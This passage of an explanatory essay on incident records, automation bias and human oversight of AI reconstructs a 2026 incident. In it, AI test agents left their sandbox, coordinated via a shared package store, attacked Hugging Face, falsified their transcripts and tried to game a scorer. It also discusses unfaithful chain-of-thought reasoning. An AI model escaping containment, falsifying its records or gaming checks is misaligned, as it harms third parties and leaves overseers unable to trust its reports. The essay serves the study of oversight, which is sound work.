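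| Speech | What someone said on a channel | Whether it was true and whether the listener took it in |
| Stated reasons | How a person explained the decision at the time | Whether that was the real reason |

Pressure readings could show that the leak stopped at 6:22 that morning, and a command log could show that someone turned the block valve's switch then. An audio recording might have caught the suggestion to turn it. With a one-line note such as "closing block valve in case relief valve is leaking", investigators would have known whether the crew had diagnosed the leak or was only guessing.

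The records are most useful together. If an operator commands a valve to close and the flow continues, the equipment is probably at fault. If the screen shows one figure and the operator announces another, the error occurred between the screen and the announcement. Such comparisons need a common clock. If the audio clock runs 30 seconds slow, a warning given 20 seconds after a command will appear to precede it.

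### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. In his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he could compare what the crew remembered with data from the ship's computers, and the two differed greatly. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his findings with the first public statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the aircraft was flying at more than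 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside the usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing, and inside the corridor.

Crew members also remembered a military identification code. An aircraft's transponder answers radar with codes. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. According to Snopes, every console showed Mode III and none showed Mode II.

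Time reported from leaks that the inquiry blamed the crew rather than the equipment, because sailors had misread the radar data. The recordings show that the radar did not measure a dive, but they don't rule out the display as a cause of the misreading. Altitude appeared as a number on small readouts, so someone had to compare successive figures during a gun battle to tell a climb from a descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the devices that displayed information on approaching targets.

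Expectation probably mattered as well. Fogarty's report used the term "scenario fulfillment" for unconsciously fitting evidence to a story one already believes. Once somebody had reported an F-14, the crew could take each new fact as support for that report. The *Vincennes* sent seven warnings on emergency frequencies, and the crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. It could equally have meant that an airline pilot was busy talking to air traffic control.

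Later writers, such as Fisher and Kingma (2001), point to a less psychological explanation. Operators looked up an aircraft by its track number. The computers had changed the airliner's number and given the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending. A sailor who entered the old number would have correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. An investigator can't tell this error from a misreading without knowing which number the sailor entered.

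People who heard "descending" over a headset may later have remembered seeing a descent. Several witnesses who agree therefore can't be treated as independent, because they may all be repeating the same announcement.

### Catching errors while the work goes on

A record helps most when someone can correct an error before anyone acts on it. In closed-loop communication, one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms or corrects the repetition. The repetition is called a read-back. Many teams add a report when the job is done:

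1. The supervisor says, "Close the block valve."
2. The operator says, "Closing the block valve."
3. The supervisor says, "Correct."
4. The operator says, "Block valve closed."

A missing or wrong read-back, like the helicopter pilot's over the Potomac, is a sign to the speaker that the message may not have arrived. An exchange on an audio channel also leaves a record of who gave the order and who received it.

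A read-back shows only that a message was heard correctly. At Three Mile Island, a colleague could have accurately repeated the report that the valve was shut, and the report would still have been false. Reports are therefore safer when they include the evidence. On the *Vincennes*, the report "track 4131, nine thousand feet, now ten thousand" would have let a colleague hear that the aircraft was climbing and might have exposed a wrong track number. Longer reports take up time on a busy channel, so a crew can reserve them for facts that could trigger an irreversible act.

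### A log that reveals tampering

After an accident, someone may want to alter a record. Engineers can make such changes easy to detect with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash.

The method is easy to follow with a toy version. Take the previous hash, multiply it by 31, add the new reading and keep the last three digits. These are three level readings, in per cent, from the Texas City tower, with a starting hash of zero:

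| Entry | Reading | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 31 × 0 + 93 = 93 | 093 |
| 2 | 88 | 31 × 93 + 88 = 2,971 | 971 |
| 3 | 80 | 31 × 971 + 80 = 30,181 | 181 |

Suppose someone changes the second reading to 78. The calculation now gives 961, which doesn't match the stored hash, 971. If the forger replaces that hash too, the third entry's hash should be 871, but the stored one is 181. To hide one change, a forger has to recalculate the hash of the changed entry and of every entry after it.

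The toy version is easy to cheat, because a reading of 1,088 would also give 971. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Even so, anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and rebuild the chain from there, or cut off the last entries. The owner must therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the forger's control. An auditor who has received the hash 181 will notice if the log ends in 871 instead.

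The chain protects an entry only from later changes. The three readings above came from a miscalibrated sensor in a tower that was filling up, and even a perfect chain would have preserved those wrong figures.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, people trusted a false record for years. Self-employed subpostmasters run many of the Post Office's branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and some went to prison.

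In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, sometimes making the change look like the subpostmaster's own work. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported a year later that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

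Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could hardly do this because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the system's error records. A tamper-evident log would have exposed secret changes to stored entries, but not false entries created by a bug. To find those, someone has to compare the accounts with something independent, such as a cash count or a customer's receipt.

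Even a reliable system can produce many false accusations. Suppose there are 15,000 branches, 30 subpostmasters steal in a given year, and the software creates a false shortfall in 0.2 per cent of branches, another 30. An expert can truthfully testify that the software works in 99.8 per cent of branches, even though half of those accused will be innocent. These figures are invented, but alarms for rare faults have the same problem.

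### Does having to answer for a decision change it?

People may also work more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested whether this reduces automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka's *Automation* describes a flight task in which students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events but failed to announce six of the 100. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew the gauges were always right.

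Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) then used this kind of task to test accountability. They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for every flight, so another demand to explain themselves may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but the researchers looked for this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

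*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. People who had been told the system could make errors checked its advice more, but those who had been told they were responsible for the decision did not. Telling people they are responsible is a mild treatment, though, and may work less well than making an appointment for them to explain their choice. Wilkins (2019) led some of 40 participants to expect an interview after working with an automated system. This affected what they shared and how they scored, but the results were "not conclusive".

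People's decisions may depend more on what they expect to explain than on whether they expect to explain anything. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that support judging people on how they decided rather than on the result. Suppose salting the roads costs a sixth of the damage that ice could cause. A road manager who leaves them unsalted when the chance of ice is 5 per cent is following the cost-loss rule, but ice will still form on one in 20 such nights. If her employer looks only at results, she will learn to salt every night.

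Patil and colleagues also find blind spots in that research. People can learn to satisfy a reviewer without deciding well. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, discusses how decisions can get worse when people try to anticipate a third party's preferences. An operator might follow an alarm she believes is false because doing so is easier to defend.

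These experiments tested the effect of expecting to be judged, which is different from being recorded. They give some reason to ask people how they checked a machine's advice, but little reason to expect that a recorder alone will make an experienced crew more careful. The case for recording depends on what investigators can learn from it.

### Surveillance, blame and hindsight

A microphone that runs all shift will also pick up jokes, complaints and private news. Staff who dislike this may have their most important conversations in the corridor, and investigators would learn less. Aviation has a workable compromise in which cockpit voice recorders overwrite old sound and US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. A control room could adopt similar rules and let a manager listen only after a defined event.

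Fear of blame can also make records worse, because people who expect punishment write less. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system that gives pilots limited protection from penalties when they report an unintentional violation. After the Flight 655 inquiry, Carlucci ordered its one administrative censure withdrawn, and no crew member was disciplined. Such leniency may help investigators get honest answers next time, but relatives of the 290 people killed could fairly object that nobody was held accountable for the mistake. A sensible rule protects people who report honest errors and punishes those who falsify or destroy records.

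Hindsight is harder to regulate. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not been told. An investigator who knows that a reactor core melted will find the warning signs more obvious than the crew did, and will find more of them if the recording is complete.

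Screen records offer a partial remedy. An investigator can show other operators the same screens in the same order, without revealing the outcome, and ask what they would do. The investigator should include some cases that ended well, so that the operators can't assume a disaster. If most of the operators make the same choice as the original crew, the fault probably lies in the display, the training or the procedure.

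### What the EU requires AI systems to log

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

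The Act's most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

Of the five records, the Act mainly covers system state and commands. For most high-risk systems, it doesn't explicitly require the log to include what the human reviewer saw or why she agreed. If a recruiter approves a hundred rejections, a log of the approvals won't show whether she checked each one carefully or just clicked. A company could also log the pages she opened and a short reason, but if she has to give a reason every time, she will probably start pasting the same one.

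Six months may also be too short for some disputes, since Horizon's victims needed records from years earlier. The Act leaves another gap by exempting research and testing before a system goes on the market. The worst AI incident of 2026 so far happened during such a test.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Many agents left their test environment, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

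In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes what its staff knew beforehand. The agents shared an internal store of software packages and had begun leaving each other messages there.

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
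- **5 July.** The store had failed the night before. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator powers, and took it offline. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.
- **7 July.** The tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.
- **19 July.** Staff noticed suspicious activity. The next day they concluded that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

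Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI found out. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Fischhoff's result is a reason not to judge the on-call staff too quickly. But responders knew about the message board on 27 June, and eight days later it was still not apparent to the leaders who needed to know. An investigator can establish this failure to pass on information without guessing what anyone should have foreseen, but would need the reasons the staff gave that day to judge the advice not to stop the test.

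Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of these outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

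The investigators worked mainly from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90 per cent of it, because many had gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

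In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record to show a different command from the one it ran. The investigators found only small trials that were easy to spot, but they acknowledge that a transcript might not reveal successful tampering on a larger scale. Agents had also gained administrator access to the machines that stored the messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but cannot rule it out. The investigators could have checked whether the messages had been changed if OpenAI had kept a hash chain of them and sent its latest hash to a separate machine every minute.

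Most transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the agents, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

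### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

Before it acts, a model of this kind writes out intermediate steps, often called its chain of thought. These steps are the nearest thing to a stated reason, and reading them changed the account of the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Hugging Face's staff could reconstruct thousands of actions from logs alone, but many of those actions would fit more than one motive. After reading the reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had found a way to produce the right answer, but assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they tried to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI had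 apparently never built that check.

A written step may still not be what led to the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator can't assume that a reason played no part just because the model didn't write it down.

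People can also give the wrong reasons for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by its quality. So an investigator should treat written reasoning as testimony and check it against the commands and the system's state. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the transcript did not explicitly say that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

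According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Nothing the agents wrote can answer that, including a model's account of its reasoning on 11 July, so investigators also need the developer's records of how it trained the model.

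## What AI advice does to the person who must judge it

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had AI agents read most of the transcripts and then had to decide whether to believe the results. Many doctors and programmers now also have to judge finished answers from AI systems, often without having worked on the problem themselves.

AI advice exposes the person who must judge it to both forms of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag).

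Both mistakes can begin as a sensible way to save effort. If one answer in 100 is wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer spends five hours checking for each error. After dozens of correct answers, most people look at the underlying data less often. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some experiments with partly automated cars also show drivers looking away from the road much more, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed.

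People who check less also get less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators must take over when the machine fails, but the machine has been doing the work that would have kept them skilled.

Later experiments broadly support her. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them and found that more automation was associated with better performance in routine work, but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. Situation awareness also fell. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. In the experiments on taking over, the automation also stopped working altogether, which is hard to miss, whereas a present-day AI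 system that gives a wrong answer usually carries on and sounds as sure as before.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which leaves 50. But she also overrides 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 errors. The final error rate is 9.5 per cent, barely better than the 10 per cent without her. If she overrides 6 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds 54 errors and the rate rises to 10.4 per cent, which is worse than with no review.

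If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she spoils, then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only when w is below ec/(1 − e). In this example the limit is about 5.6 per cent. If the AI improves until it errs in 2 per cent of cases, the limit drops to about 1 per cent. A reviewer who used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them simply because the AI has improved.

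Some errors are usually worse than others, which this count ignores. If the system approves payments, a fraudulent one might cost $10,000 and a needless refusal $100. The reviewer would then save $500,000 by correcting 50 wrong approvals, while 54 wrong refusals would cost only $5,400. Review is easiest to justify when the action is hard to undo and delay does little harm.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person alone was better than the AI, presumably because someone who is good at a task is also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

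### Doctors given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

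| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors over the 40 mammograms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the review formula to the other two. The suggestions alone were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than that. The other radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and overrode about a fifth of the right ones. Since nobody rated mammograms without suggestions, the experiment can't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. An error rate of 30 per cent is also much higher than a hospital would probably tolerate in a real product.

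Newer trials use real chatbots. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, as about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that length did not protect them fully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, suggests that such physicians are vulnerable even when they choose for themselves whether to consult AI.

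In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made accurate decisions about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made people less accurate than they were without help. The overall effect of such a system depends on how often it is wrong, and in experiments, the researchers choose that rate.

People also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a larger trial, which Stig Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021, software listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted some of the dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of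 confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one alert in eight concerned a confirmed arrest, so the dispatchers had reason not to trust the alerts much.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The paper describes this as compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring, but a doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and still write it up in her own words, and the comparison did not test what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

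### Losing the skill to check

The clearest warning that doctors may lose skill through lack of practice comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after it.

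The doctors may have come to rely on the markers and searched less carefully without them. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which studies the same question in Norway, still describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes these skills as scarce.

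Learners may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with and without AI and found better quality measures among those trained with it. They used existing records and studied only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have changed the result. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a beginner can learn from the markers what a polyp looks like, while an expert who already knows may gain little from them and get out of the habit of searching.

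### Confidence scores and explanations

If checking everything is too slow, reviewers need to know where to look. Suppose the AI marks 200 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 70 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200 will find an error in about one case out of three, compared with about one in 27 among the other 800. She avoids four-fifths of the work but misses the 30 errors that the AI did not mark as doubtful.

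In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model sorted software tools by what they could do, so that a user could forbid whole categories, such as those that delete files. The model let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person would cut this only to 11 per cent, because the model was confident in most of its errors, and would raise needless interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent.

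People must also use a model's confidence score well. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing the score helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not, but did not improve their decisions. An independent source of doubt may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

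The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The light seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show a doctor which of the six cases has wrong advice. The light works like a second alarm on the same tank and has the same weakness. If all the models learned from similar material, they may share an error and all show green.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explaining an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It is easy to produce a fluent argument for a false conclusion. An explanation helps mainly when it makes the advice quicker to check, for example by pointing to the laboratory result a diagnosis depends on.

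### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This stops the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for their thinking, and it draws attention to cases where the two disagree.

Suppose an AI errs in 10 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer errs in 20 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they will both be wrong in 2 and disagree in 26, and the AI will be right in 18 of those 26. The final error rate is 20 per cent if the reviewer always keeps her first answer and 10 per cent if she always defers to the AI. To do better than the AI alone, she has to take a second look at the disagreements and get more than 18 of the 26 (69 per cent) right. If she gets 80 per cent right, the final error rate falls to 7.2 per cent.

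Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing, with ordinary explanations. People either made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with explanations alone. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that picks its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop them.

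The method suits a single diagnosis better than a long piece of work. A doctor can write down her own reading of a scan in seconds, but a programmer who first had to write the whole program would not need the AI.

### Showing an agent's plan and reasoning

AI agents can also write more than a person has time to review. If an agent writes 50,000 words of actions and reasoning in an hour, someone who reads 250 words a minute can read only 30 per cent of it in that time, with no time left to check anything. Designers therefore have to choose what to show the reviewer.

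In 2014 Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of what a display should show about an AI agent, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The display should show first what the agent is doing and plans to do, then why, and then the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is. In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model with people who had to accept or reject an agent's plan, which was sometimes wrong, for a group of unmanned vehicles. People chose better when they saw the agent's reasoning and forecast as well as its plan, and they didn't report more workload. They also trusted the agent more.

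The results are less encouraging for an agent that browses the web than for that short choice between prepared plans. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies at a large technology firm, with 12 employees in each. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

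The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach was reasonable, but an agent can take the right steps and still copy down the wrong price.

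Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions for their third study. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With 12 participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. A manager who relied on users' opinions of the display would have counted their extra confidence as a success.

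### Work that looks finished

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained why; and in two, it contained an error but passed them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

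People corrected 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the error, and a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

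A visible failure made people more careful for a while. They caught half of the hidden errors that came right after such a failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect fades.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for approval before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to do this by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

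In August 2026 Anthropic switched most individual and small-team users to an automatic check, which blocks risky commands and lets the others through. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97 per cent of prompts. This alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89 per cent).

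In this experiment, adding tired human testers to the automatic check would have helped only slightly. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together the two would have stopped 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have hurt them. The company also doesn't say how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in the experiment, a number that is required for the review formula. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that more careful users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

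Yan's experiment produced a much higher figure. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They used one of three systems:

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
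| An AI model passes safe actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The prompts were few and in plain language, and unrequested actions were common, all of which probably helped. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A dangerous command in a long programming session is closer to the rare case.

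Rules set in advance did worst because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions posed little danger, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, so part of this "overreach" may have been welcome. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment.

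A prompt may also give the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

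Even a clear prompt shows the user only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, a user might reasonably let an agent read a customer list, then compress a file, then upload a file, when only the three steps together would leak the list.

Users seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic found that they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. Fewer, larger decisions would leave time to examine each one. But an agent can take bad steps even when its plan is sound, as in the aquarium task, so someone or something still has to watch what it does.

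### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that the problem gets worse with time and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to follow more than they can read and approve it at the agent's pace, and they do less of the work that would keep their judgement sharp. They are then poorly placed to notice when the agent makes a rare and serious mistake.

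Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that earlier writers on automation did not need to consider. Developers train many AI systems on human approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing it, which would make the next round of oversight harder. The parts of this loop are plausible, since users are known to prefer models that flatter them, but showing that the whole loop occurs would require evidence that reviewers' fatigue had changed how a later model behaved.

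The argument combines short-term fatigue with long-term loss of skill, and the evidence is much stronger for fatigue. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, though a night's sleep may reverse that decline. The best evidence for lasting loss of skill is the Polish colonoscopy study, but its doctors were using AI to find polyps rather than supervising an agent. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding hidden errors than those who seldom did, though with 36 people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

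Professional programmers may also be more careful than the experiments suggest. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 experienced developers at work and a survey of others, argues that they stay in control of their agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who oversee an agent's work from setup and planning through checking the results. Neither finding shows how many errors developers miss, and people who felt in control in the coding experiment missed most of the hidden errors. Thirteen of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey worried that subtle bugs would pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

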